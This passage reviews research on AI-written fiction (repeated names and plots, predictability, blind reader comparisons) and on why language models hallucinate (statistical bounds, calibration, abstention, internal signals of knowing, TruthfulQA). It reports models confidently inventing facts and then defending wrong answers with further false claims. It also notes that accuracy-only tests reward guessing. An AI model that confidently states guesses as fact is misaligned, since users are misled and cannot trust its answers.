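| Ban | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Reviewer model | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Speculative naming, strict | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban removed the most common names, but the models then overused others. Gemma used Hemlock 44 times. Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely names characters, named 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine under the ban. Banning a few names does not flatten the distribution over the rest, so the model uses the next most likely ones. Asking the model in general terms to avoid clichéd names did not help, and neither did letting it reason before writing.

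Speculative naming reduced repetition by 95%. The placeholders and lists of candidates alone reduced it by 89%, without any record of past names. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation, and there is little evidence that readers find its stories better. Three annotators, one of them the paper's first author, compared its stories with ordinary ones. They preferred its names in six of the eight comparisons that produced a clear verdict, but found the ordinary stories more creative in seven of ten, and chance could explain both results.

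These favourites do not simply reflect how common the names are. In French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of newborns in the French register. Names from published fiction would be a fairer baseline, but using them is unlikely to close so large a gap. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one recurring combination, Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of an open model. Thousands of similar stories can apparently change a model's habits, whereas Fortier and colleagues' food metaphors suggested that a single odd example does little.

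### Plots that repeat

In Franz Kafka's short story "Give It Up", a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, had GPT-4 continue the story 100 times from the man's question. None of the continuations resembled Kafka's ending. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark. Each ending is plausible on its own, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the model often repeats the same details.

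To measure this kind of repetition, the researchers divided stories into short segments. For each segment, they cut the story off at every earlier point j and had a model write 20 new continuations. GPT-4 then judged whether each continuation contained a similar plot event. If pⱼ is the share that did, the segment's score is

Σ λʲ × (−log pⱼ) / Σ λʲ

with λ = 0.9, so that continuations from early in the story count more. An event that appears in half of all continuations scores 0.69, and one that appears in a twentieth scores 3.00.

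One human-written story begins with a note under the door that reads "DUCK!" The passage in which the neighbours turn out to have the same note scores 13.82. The next passage, in which they ask why they should care but stay interested, scores 3.00. The ending, in which a woman emerges from the last apartment with a note that reads "Goose", also scores 13.82.

In tests with 50 prompts from an online writing forum and 50 summaries of television episodes, human stories scored much higher than stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. The two models also repeated each other. Replacing Llama's own continuations with GPT-4's raised the scores of Llama's stories by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, while human stories were more than 6 points ahead. The scores correlated at 0.55 with how surprising four human judges found each segment.

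The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. A score of 13.82 corresponds to a probability of one in a million, and 20 continuations are too few to establish a probability that low, so the averages depend heavily on how the researchers scored events that never recurred. They also compared human stories only with models' continuations. Several people writing from the same prompt might repeat one another too, though probably fewer than half would direct Kafka's traveller to the second left.

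Model stories were also paced differently from human ones. Their scores were more likely to drop sharply after a surprising event, and Xu and colleagues found that these drops usually occurred where the story wrapped up hastily without resolving the suspense. Human writers introduced complications more gradually and resolved more plot threads.

The researchers had GPT-4 write one story in steps, producing 100 candidates for each segment and keeping the most unusual. This raised the score by 5.3 points but took 2,000 times as many calls to the model. In a more precise measurement with 100 continuations, the story still scored 6.4 points below a human story from the same prompt.

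### How predictable model fiction is

Repeated plots suggest that models produce likelier events than writers do. Sui (2026) tested this at the level of sentences in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*. The material included short stories published in *The New Yorker* from 2010 to 2019 and stories by skilled writers from workshops. Sui gave a model the beginning of a story and sampled as many tokens as the author's next sentence contained, at temperature 1 with no cutoff. Sui then compared the two versions by their average surprise per token under the same model, which is the same quantity as the pretraining loss.

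Across 28 open models, the author's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising as the model's own. The ratios for some of the models on *The New Yorker* stories were:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 |

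Base models from different companies had nearly the same ratio. Post-training widened the gap in most families, but not in Llama or Mistral, and widened it less in larger models. Reasoning versions were generally no closer to human writers than the base models. None of the models tested had more than 32 billion parameters, so the gap could be smaller for the leading models.

The ratio depends on both how predictably the model writes and how badly it predicts the author. Suppose an author chooses between two words with equal probability, while the model gives them 90% and 10%. The average surprise under the model is then 1.20 for the author's choice and 0.33 for the model's own, a ratio of 3.7. But the entropy of the author's choice is 0.69, only 2.1 times that of the model's. Sui therefore probably exaggerates the difference in stating that models write with two to four times less entropy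 than people.

Partly for this reason, Sui relies more on another measure, pointwise mutual information. For each token of a sentence it is

log P(token | story and sentence so far) − log P(token | sentence so far)

A high value means that the earlier story makes the sentence much more predictable. The models' own sentences scored 1.4 to 2.6 higher than the authors'. In a comparison of text types, the gap was 2.15 for creative writing and about 1.7 for essays and news, although the ratio of surprise was similar for all three. This measure does not remove the bias entirely, because the model that scored each generated sentence had also written it with the earlier story as context. Sui reports that tests with a separate scoring model support the design.

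Sui also tested whether less predictable writing is better. A model trained on expert writers' preferences scored each passage, and its scores correlated only weakly with surprise, at an average of 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text. Sui calls the link strong, but a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in scores. In about a third of the cases, quality peaked at a level of surprise 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above average and then declined, though the curve was slight. The relationship is consistent across models and fits the idea that good prose departs from the obvious. It doesn't show that making a model less predictable would improve its prose, and raising the temperature to a high level usually makes the prose worse.

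### Trained writers against prompted and fine-tuned models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. For each of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, three of the writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro together wrote the same number of passages. The writers and models received the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

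The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt, and trained the copies to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts. They left the original passages used for the writing tasks out of the training data.

The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them. They chose the AI passage about this often:

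| | Style: experts | Style: general readers | Quality: experts | Quality: general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 51% | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 80% | 58% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted models follow from the paper's odds ratios, which make preferences look stronger than they are. For example, the ratio of 8.16 for experts' judgements of style corresponds to choosing the AI passage 74% of the time, not to a preference of eight to one. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which is the same as squaring the odds of choosing the AI passage. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterwards. Those figures would fit majority verdicts in 124 of 150 pairs and 56 of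 90.

General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organisation, and often preferred the passage that was easier to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. General readers hardly agreed with one another about quality, whereas experts agreed moderately about the prompted passages and more strongly about the fine-tuned ones. Averaging general readers' votes can therefore favour easier passages even when no single reader has a strong preference.

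Fine-tuning also removed many signs of AI writing. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to reject the passages that Pangram rated most likely to be AI-generated. Cliché density accounted for only 16% of this link.

### Can imitation produce excellent prose?

The reversal is strong evidence against the claim that imitation can produce only mediocre prose. Fine-tuning on an author's books is plainly imitation, since it trains the model to predict the author's text without rewarding quality. The prompted models were given 20 excerpts by the author but still wrote in their usual style. Fine-tuning shifted the mixture of writers that the model imitates towards one highly skilled writer. The amount of text available for fine-tuning made little difference, and the median cost was $81 per author.

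The experiment does not show that models write as well as Han Kang, however, because it compared GPT-4o with early-career writers who were imitating someone else's voice and may write better in their own. The instructions specified what should happen, so neither the model nor the writers had to invent a plot. Only one passage per author came from a fine-tuned model, and 450 words are too few to show whether a model can sustain a novel.

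After learning that they had preferred AI passages, many of the writers lost confidence in their own judgement. In interviews, some came to see the value of writing in the process and the writer's intention rather than in the quality of the text.

### Named styles and verse

Compared with prompting, fine-tuning raised the AI's share of preferences by a median of 34 percentage points for style but only 13 for quality. One would expect this gap from next-token prediction. An author's sentence lengths, vocabulary and punctuation recur on every page, so a model sees thousands of examples. But a novelist may withhold a crucial fact for 200 pages only once in a book, and a 650-word training excerpt is too short to show it. The model can therefore learn an author's style without learning how the author builds a story.

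Verse poses a similar problem, because rhyme is easier to notice and reward than a poem's development. Early versions of ChatGPT rhymed even when users asked for free verse or for imitations of Walt Whitman, who seldom rhymed. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern attributes this to preference training, probably combined with tokenisation, the preferences of human raters, or both.

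Gwern does not spell out the mechanism, but a plausible explanation starts with tokens, which hide the letters and sounds of words. A model therefore has to learn from examples that "night" rhymes with "light", which makes familiar rhymes much safer than unusual ones. Raters can also recognise a rhyming poem at a glance, while free verse takes more effort to judge. If they reward rhyme even slightly, preference training can amplify that preference until the model almost always rhymes, as it does with other small differences in reward. Metre is harder to learn than rhyme because it depends on syllables and stress throughout the line, which tokens also hide.

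Gwern describes a similar rhythm in chatbot prose, which repeatedly moves from a statement to its negation and ends paragraphs with an antithesis. Removing the phrase "it's not X but Y" does not remove this pattern, so a list of banned phrases is likely to fail for the same reason as a list of banned names.

Gwern argues that a chatbot's bland output shows only a lower bound on how well the underlying model can write. The logic is sound, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o is a good example, since a modest amount of training revealed abilities that prompting had not. But a lower bound doesn't show how much better the underlying model is. Gwern also cites GPT-3 stories from 2020 that still read well, but someone chose which stories to publish, so they may be much better than typical output.

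### Rival explanations of flat prose

In the fine-tuning experiment, more next-token prediction on better text improved the prose. This is strong evidence against the view, held by critics such as Atomic Object and Cohen, that next-token prediction itself is at fault. Pretraining still contributes to the problem. Base models already write more predictable sentences than professional authors do, and much of the text they learn from is mediocre.

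Gwern, Sui and many researchers who study diversity put most of the blame on preference training. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook on human feedback, largely agrees in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, arguing that style competes with many other goals during training and is harder to measure than most of them. Averaging the preferences of many users also suppresses quirks that some readers would love. Paid annotators also have a reason to prefer simple answers, because they often earn a fixed amount per comparison and rich text takes longer to read.

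Automated judges may add to the problem. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of stories in which a model wrote the worse story and either a human or a model wrote the better one. The reward models were significantly less accurate when a human had written the better story, so training with them would push a model away from human writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a language model's scores favoured model-written stories and differed from human ratings on all 11 dimensions of creativity, although neither the model nor the human raters were told who had written each story. This is another reason to be cautious about the AI judge that overwhelmingly preferred the stories of the post-trained Olmo 3 models.

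Lambert also points to product incentives. Most users want information quickly, developers will not sacrifice mathematics or coding for better prose, and companies train their models to be neutral on sensitive subjects. Lambert's example is GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better prose than other models but was slow and expensive, so OpenAI soon withdrew it. These incentives explain why companies have not fixed the problem, but they affect the prose only through choices about data, rewards and model size, so they are compatible with the explanation from preference training.

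Others think the prose is flat because it has no author with something to say. Tures's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* quotes the journalists who made a *New York Times* quiz on AI writing, who summarise this view as the claim that AI lacks worldly experience. In Lambert's version, good writing depends on voice, which requires strong opinions and a consistent personality, and developers could train a model to have both. The blind comparisons show that readers can prefer short passages with no such author. But the instructions for those passages supplied the content and a real novelist supplied the voice, so the objection may still apply to a model that has to choose what to write about.

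As an explanation, preference training has the most direct evidence, especially for the difference between base models and assistants. It explains the narrow range and many of the stock habits better than it explains weak plots, which may be due more to the difficulty of learning long-range structure from limited examples.

### Blind tests in 2026

Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost publishing deals and shops have pulled books from their shelves after accusations of AI use.

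In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a blind quiz in which readers chose between human and AI passages. According to Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, more than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI text. The newspaper had asked Claude to choose strong pieces of existing writing and write its own version of each. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post about the quiz, objects that some of the human samples were not especially good and that readers of American poetry would recognise one at once. FlowingData (2026) points out that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence and that longer ones would probably favour human writers. With so many readers, the preference for AI text is very unlikely to be chance, but the margin is narrow and an AI chose the human passages.

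In the first experiment of *Bot or not*, a study by Deena Weisberg of Villanova University and colleagues, 1,498 adults each read one complete story by a person or by ChatGPT. They rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they also gave any story higher ratings if the researchers said that a person had written it, whether or not that was true. Readers could not tell the two kinds apart, and AI stories labelled as human received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). The study used only three human stories, and ChatGPT based its three on them, according to the Beijing News's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). The result therefore depends heavily on which stories the researchers chose, and ChatGPT did not have to invent a premise.

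Neither test had expert readers compare the strongest models of late 2026 with professional fiction. *Fabula* reports that models' creative writing appears to be improving, but the best evidence from expert readers is still about GPT-4o and other models of its generation.

Recent models still leave traces that other models can detect. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) reported that leading models can identify whether a human or an AI wrote a single text. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 could also tell almost perfectly which of the three largest AI companies had made the model that wrote a text. Their explanations mentioned well-known traits of AI writing, so some of these traits remain even where ordinary readers no longer notice or mind them.

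## Why a model can be fluent and still state false facts

Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, in day-month format and only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. The real date is in autumn, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. The model had learned how people write dates but had not learned Kalai's birthday. It guessed even though the prompt allowed it not to answer.

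### Why grammar is easier to learn than birthdays

Grammar and spelling follow rules that apply in nearly every document, and a model that has learned a rule can use it in new sentences. Birthdays follow no such rule, so knowing ten thousand of them doesn't help anyone guess the next. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) describe this difference using the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that a family of rules can label in every possible way. The dimension is very large for birthdays, because any group of people could have any combination of them. Grammar has a more compact description and a lower dimension. A larger dimension generally means that learning takes more examples.

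The pretraining loss adds to the imbalance, because it is a sum over all tokens and only a few of them determine whether a sentence is true. In "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", only the date does. A model that hasn't learned the date has an expected loss of about log 365, or 5.9, on that part of the sentence. If the date appears once in the training text, learning it reduces the total loss by about 5.9. A punctuation rule that lowers the loss by 0.01 on one token in a hundred would reduce the total by 1.5 billion over 15 trillion tokens, as much as learning about 250 million such birthdays.

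Learning to write fluently also teaches a model to guess. In human text, "Mia Holdner's birthday is" is nearly always followed by a date, and rarely by an admission that the writer doesn't know it. A model that predicts text well therefore writes a date too, even if it gives no single date a high probability. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model made up whole sentences of this kind, nearly all of them would be false.

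### From writing to judging

A calibrated language model that can't reliably tell true statements from false ones must sometimes write false ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved this in a 2025 OpenAI preprint and published the current version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in 2026.

The proof divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. It assumes that the training text contains no errors. The generation error, err, is the probability that the model writes a text from E.

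The proof then introduces a second task, which is to judge whether a given text is valid. Half of the test cases come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random errors from E. Any language model can do this task if we count a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Writing err_iiv for the share of cases it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the theorem is

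err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the share of real text they make up.

For example, suppose the training source gives the birthdays of 100 people equally often. With 365 possible dates for each person, there are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. A model that knows 80 of the birthdays mentions each person 1% of the time, with the right date for those 80 and a random date for the other 20. The threshold is 1/36,400, or 0.002747%.

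| Statements | Number | Probability of each | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, date known | 80 | 1% | Valid |
| True, date unknown | 20 | 0.002740% | Error |
| False, about the 20 people | 7,280 | 0.002740% | Error |
| False, about the 80 people | 29,120 | 0 | Error |

The model misclassifies only the 20 true statements whose dates it hasn't learned. Each makes up 0.5% of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The model is calibrated at the threshold because the 80 learned statements make up 80% of both its output and the real text. The theorem therefore implies that at least 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%, of its output is false. The actual figure is 19.9%, because a random date is right one time in 365.

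The factor of 2 comes from the way the test mixes true and false statements. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model classifies one as valid, it generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the statement's share of the test.

True statements that the model rejects also make up half as large a share of the test as they do of real text. A calibrated model gives the statements below the threshold the same total probability as they have in real text. The true statements among them have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the total must be the probability of false statements.

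### What calibration adds

The bound still holds for models that never write anything false. Horokh and Rizzo consider one that always writes "I don't know". It makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1 because real text contains many other statements. A model that only repeated the 80 known birthdays would also make no errors. These statements would make up 100% of its output but only 80% of real text, so δ would be 0.20 and the bound would fall below zero.

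Pretraining discourages this kind of silence. The model that repeats 80 birthdays would have infinite loss the first time a text mentioned one of the other 20 people. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss as one scales all probabilities above the threshold together. Pretraining therefore tends to keep δ small, for the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues gave for the calibration of base models.

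But calibration is a weak requirement. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero, even though almost everything it wrote would be false.

### Facts that appear once

In the example, we knew that the model lacked 20 of the birthdays, but nobody can directly count the facts missing from real training text. Kalai and Vempala's original result therefore uses an estimate by Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

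Suppose the training text contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in the text. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining 999 did not include that person's birthday. So the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday the model has never seen. A base model that always answers can only guess in those cases, so it should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

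The number of singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data, indicates how many other facts are missing from it altogether. The model does not necessarily get the singletons themselves wrong, and an ideal model would memorise all 200. If a real model forgets some of them, its error rate will be higher.

Kalai and Vempala proved the result for models that write without a prompt and never abstain. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to training text that includes answers such as "I don't know". With N training examples and a singleton rate sr (the number of singletons divided by N), their bound for birthdays holds with a probability of at least 99%:

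err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term allows for chance and is large unless N is large. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is:

| Birthday statements in the training text | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | None |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

The example with 1,000 statements illustrates the reasoning, but that sample is too small for the theorem to guarantee anything. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about the singleton rate, so no general lower bound could be much higher.

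### Assumptions and other causes of error

The theorem about singletons assumes that the training text is free of errors, that users' questions resemble those in the training text, and that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. For example, real text contains mistakes, and a model can learn to repeat them as imitative falsehoods.

The theorem also assumes that facts are random and unrelated, which can make it too pessimistic because some facts can be worked out from others. For example, a model that has read one twin's birthday can usually infer the other's.

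The singleton rate also fails to explain some well-known errors. Chatbots have often invented books and articles, even though most real publications appear many times online, in catalogues, CVs and other papers' references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores such titles less reliably than a database would. The more general theorem covers this case, because it applies whenever a model is poor at distinguishing valid statements from invalid ones, whatever the cause.

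"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, as its simplest example of a poor model. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only the words "out of", so it assigns the same probabilities to "her mind" and "his mind" as it would if the sentence began with "He". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

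Splitting text into tokens causes a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word "DEEPSEEK" as pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K. When asked ten times to count the letter D, it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and correctly answered 1.

### A test on small models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training text. They first trained bigram models, which predict each word or name from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. The models also became less well calibrated, and the bound subtracts miscalibration, so the result is compatible with it.

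Researchers then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and deliberately made some of the models overconfident. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, with a singleton rate of 28%, T5-Small's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

The method worked less well on GPT-2, whose architecture is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may produce the repeated facts too often. Their results support the idea that miscalibration can reduce false statements, but don't yet provide a practical remedy for large models.

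### Abstaining and looking things up

The theorem is about base models, and an assistant doesn't have to remain calibrated. OpenAI's preprint describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

Abstaining also reduces errors in real models. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro 4,326 factual questions and had it answer each one twice. The model then compared its two answers and abstained if they conflicted. Wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of the total, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Tests that count only right answers would therefore reward guessing over abstaining, which helps explain why hallucination persists after post-training.

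Letting a model look facts up can help even if the database contains only the training text, because the model may garble a title it has seen many times. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for a model to misreport a document in its prompt, since a system can check the answer against the document. Search helps less with mistakes such as miscounted letters, and it may not find an answer.

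Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model writes a statement that was not in its training text. They show that under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops making new statements. More training text doesn't solve the problem as long as the model continues to make them.

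This conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that few of them are true. These assumptions are reasonable for birthdays but not for "17 + 38 = 55", which a model can work out without having read it.

### Claims that no model can avoid hallucination

Other researchers claim that every possible language model must hallucinate. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues for this with a classic method called diagonalisation. Imagine a list of all models and a list of all questions. We then define the "truth" so that its answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, its answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on:

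| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| "Truth" | No | Yes | No |

One theorem defines a set of correct answers about which every model is wrong at least once, and a second defines a set about which every model is wrong infinitely often. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that hallucination is pervasive and that models free of it are mathematically impossible.

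The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on the errors that users encounter. It defines the truth after the models have given their answers, so it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about anything people ask, such as the capitals of countries. It also counts any answer that differs from this truth as a hallucination, including "I don't know". OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. It argues that no model will answer every question correctly, because some are unanswerable, but that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

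There can also be infinitely many errors that are still very rare. For example, there are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven among the first million whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that the theorem is less alarming in practice than it sounds. It notes that infinitely many mathematical functions are impossible to compute, yet computers are useful because they can compute many of the practical ones.

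*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a different theorem, about how a model answers rather than what it can learn. Under this theorem, for some models and questions, the step that combines the model's knowledge can't have every desirable property at once. A system might still avoid false statements by giving up one of the other properties.

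Research on "language generation in the limit" describes the trade-off between avoiding errors and producing varied output more precisely. In this idealised setting, a program sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones without being told which of its strings are invalid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a program can eventually stop making mistakes, but its output may become less varied as a result. OpenAI's preprint cites proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or leave out some valid output.

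*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies programs that never stop making mistakes but make them at a rate that falls to zero, for example only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Such programs can generate from some collections of languages that programs with only a finite number of errors cannot. A similar trade-off exists between the error rate and the share of the language that a program covers.

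### Internal signals of knowing

A model can decline to answer at the right times only if it has an internal signal that distinguishes what it has learned from what it hasn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

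The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction was active for "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another, the "unknown" direction, was active for altered versions of these names: "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both directions worked for all four kinds of entity, and the "unknown" direction was also more active for songs released after the model's training.

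To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or removed them in the chat version of the model:

- Strengthening the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made the model decline a question about a famous player.
- Removing the "unknown" direction greatly reduced the number of refusals.
- Strengthening the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals. When the question was about Wilson Brown, a made-up player whom the model normally said it didn't know, it now invented facts.

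The "unknown" direction seems to work by weakening the components that normally retrieve facts about an entity. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

The researchers found these directions in the base model, which suggests that post-training used an existing signal to teach the model to decline. A base model can have the signal and still invent facts, because its task is to continue the text. Kalai and Vempala write that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is only to predict text.

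In the Wilson Brown example, the signal misfires and the model treats an unfamiliar name as familiar. It then tries to recall a fact it hasn't learned and writes a plausible one instead. This could also happen without any interference, because the signal is about the entity rather than the particular fact. A model may recognise a player's name and have learned the player's team but not the birthplace. Because the experiment strengthened the signal artificially, it shows that a misfire can cause a false answer, but not how many ordinary hallucinations begin this way.

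### Errors that lead to further errors

A false statement can also lead to others in the same answer, because the model continues from its own text. Suppose we ask a model whether 127 is prime and it starts with "No". An explanation that fits this answer has to name two factors, so the model may write that 127 is 7 times 19. If we asked it for 7 times 19 separately, it might correctly answer 133.

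In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with false claims. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%, so many of these errors did not come from missing knowledge. Newer models may behave differently.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes this snowballing to learned associations between pieces of text. For example, a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely to follow, even where it doesn't belong. A false statement in the answer likewise makes the text that usually accompanies it more likely. A false premise in the user's question can have the same effect. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation.

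Kalai and Vempala argue that writing one token at a time does not in itself cause false statements, because multiplying next-token probabilities can represent any distribution over whole texts. For example, if asked whether 127 is prime, a perfect predictor trained on error-free text would give "No" a probability of zero as the first word, since no correct answer begins that way. Real networks, however, have limited computation for each token and may have to start an answer before finishing the computation it depends on. Writing out the reasoning first can help, as it did when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out "DEEPSEEK" before counting its letters.

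## False statements learned from human writers and demonstrations

Some of what people write is false, so a model that has learned its training text well can repeat those falsehoods. Post-training on human demonstrations can add more errors, because a model that copies people's answers also copies their confidence, even where it doesn't know what they knew.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under a model's training distribution. For example, GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, which many people believe and repeat. GPT-3 also answered 14,812 when asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, which is 152,643. Hardly anyone has written that wrong answer, so the mistake came from being bad at multiplication. A larger model should make fewer mistakes in multiplication, but it may repeat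 more misconceptions because it imitates human text more closely.

To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tried many candidates on the largest GPT-3 model, dropped those it consistently got right, and kept 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. The models answered using greedy decoding.

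An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was always truthful. The researchers therefore also judged whether each answer was informative:

| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, best prompt | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Human baseline | 94% | 87% | 6% |

The human baseline came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. GPT-3's 58% came from a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. Different prompts changed how often GPT-3's answers were truthful but had no significant effect on how often they were both truthful and informative, so the prompts that increased truthfulness did so mostly by producing more evasive answers.

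Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family, a pattern called inverse scaling. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. In response to a question about what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model generated the answer that you smash a mirror. A larger model's answer was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest model's answer was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

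### Telling copied misconceptions from other errors

Unusual phrasing is a poor explanation for the errors. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. An invented example is replacing the mirror with a window. If the phrasing had caused the errors, the models should have failed many of these control questions too, but larger models did better on them in every family. Ignorance is also a poor explanation, because larger models usually know more.

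Two other checks support this. Rewording the questions barely changed the scores, and GPT-Neo/J showed the same inverse scaling as GPT-3 even though the researchers had not used it to select the questions. Lin and colleagues accept that some errors may have other causes related to the meaning of the questions, which these checks cannot rule out.

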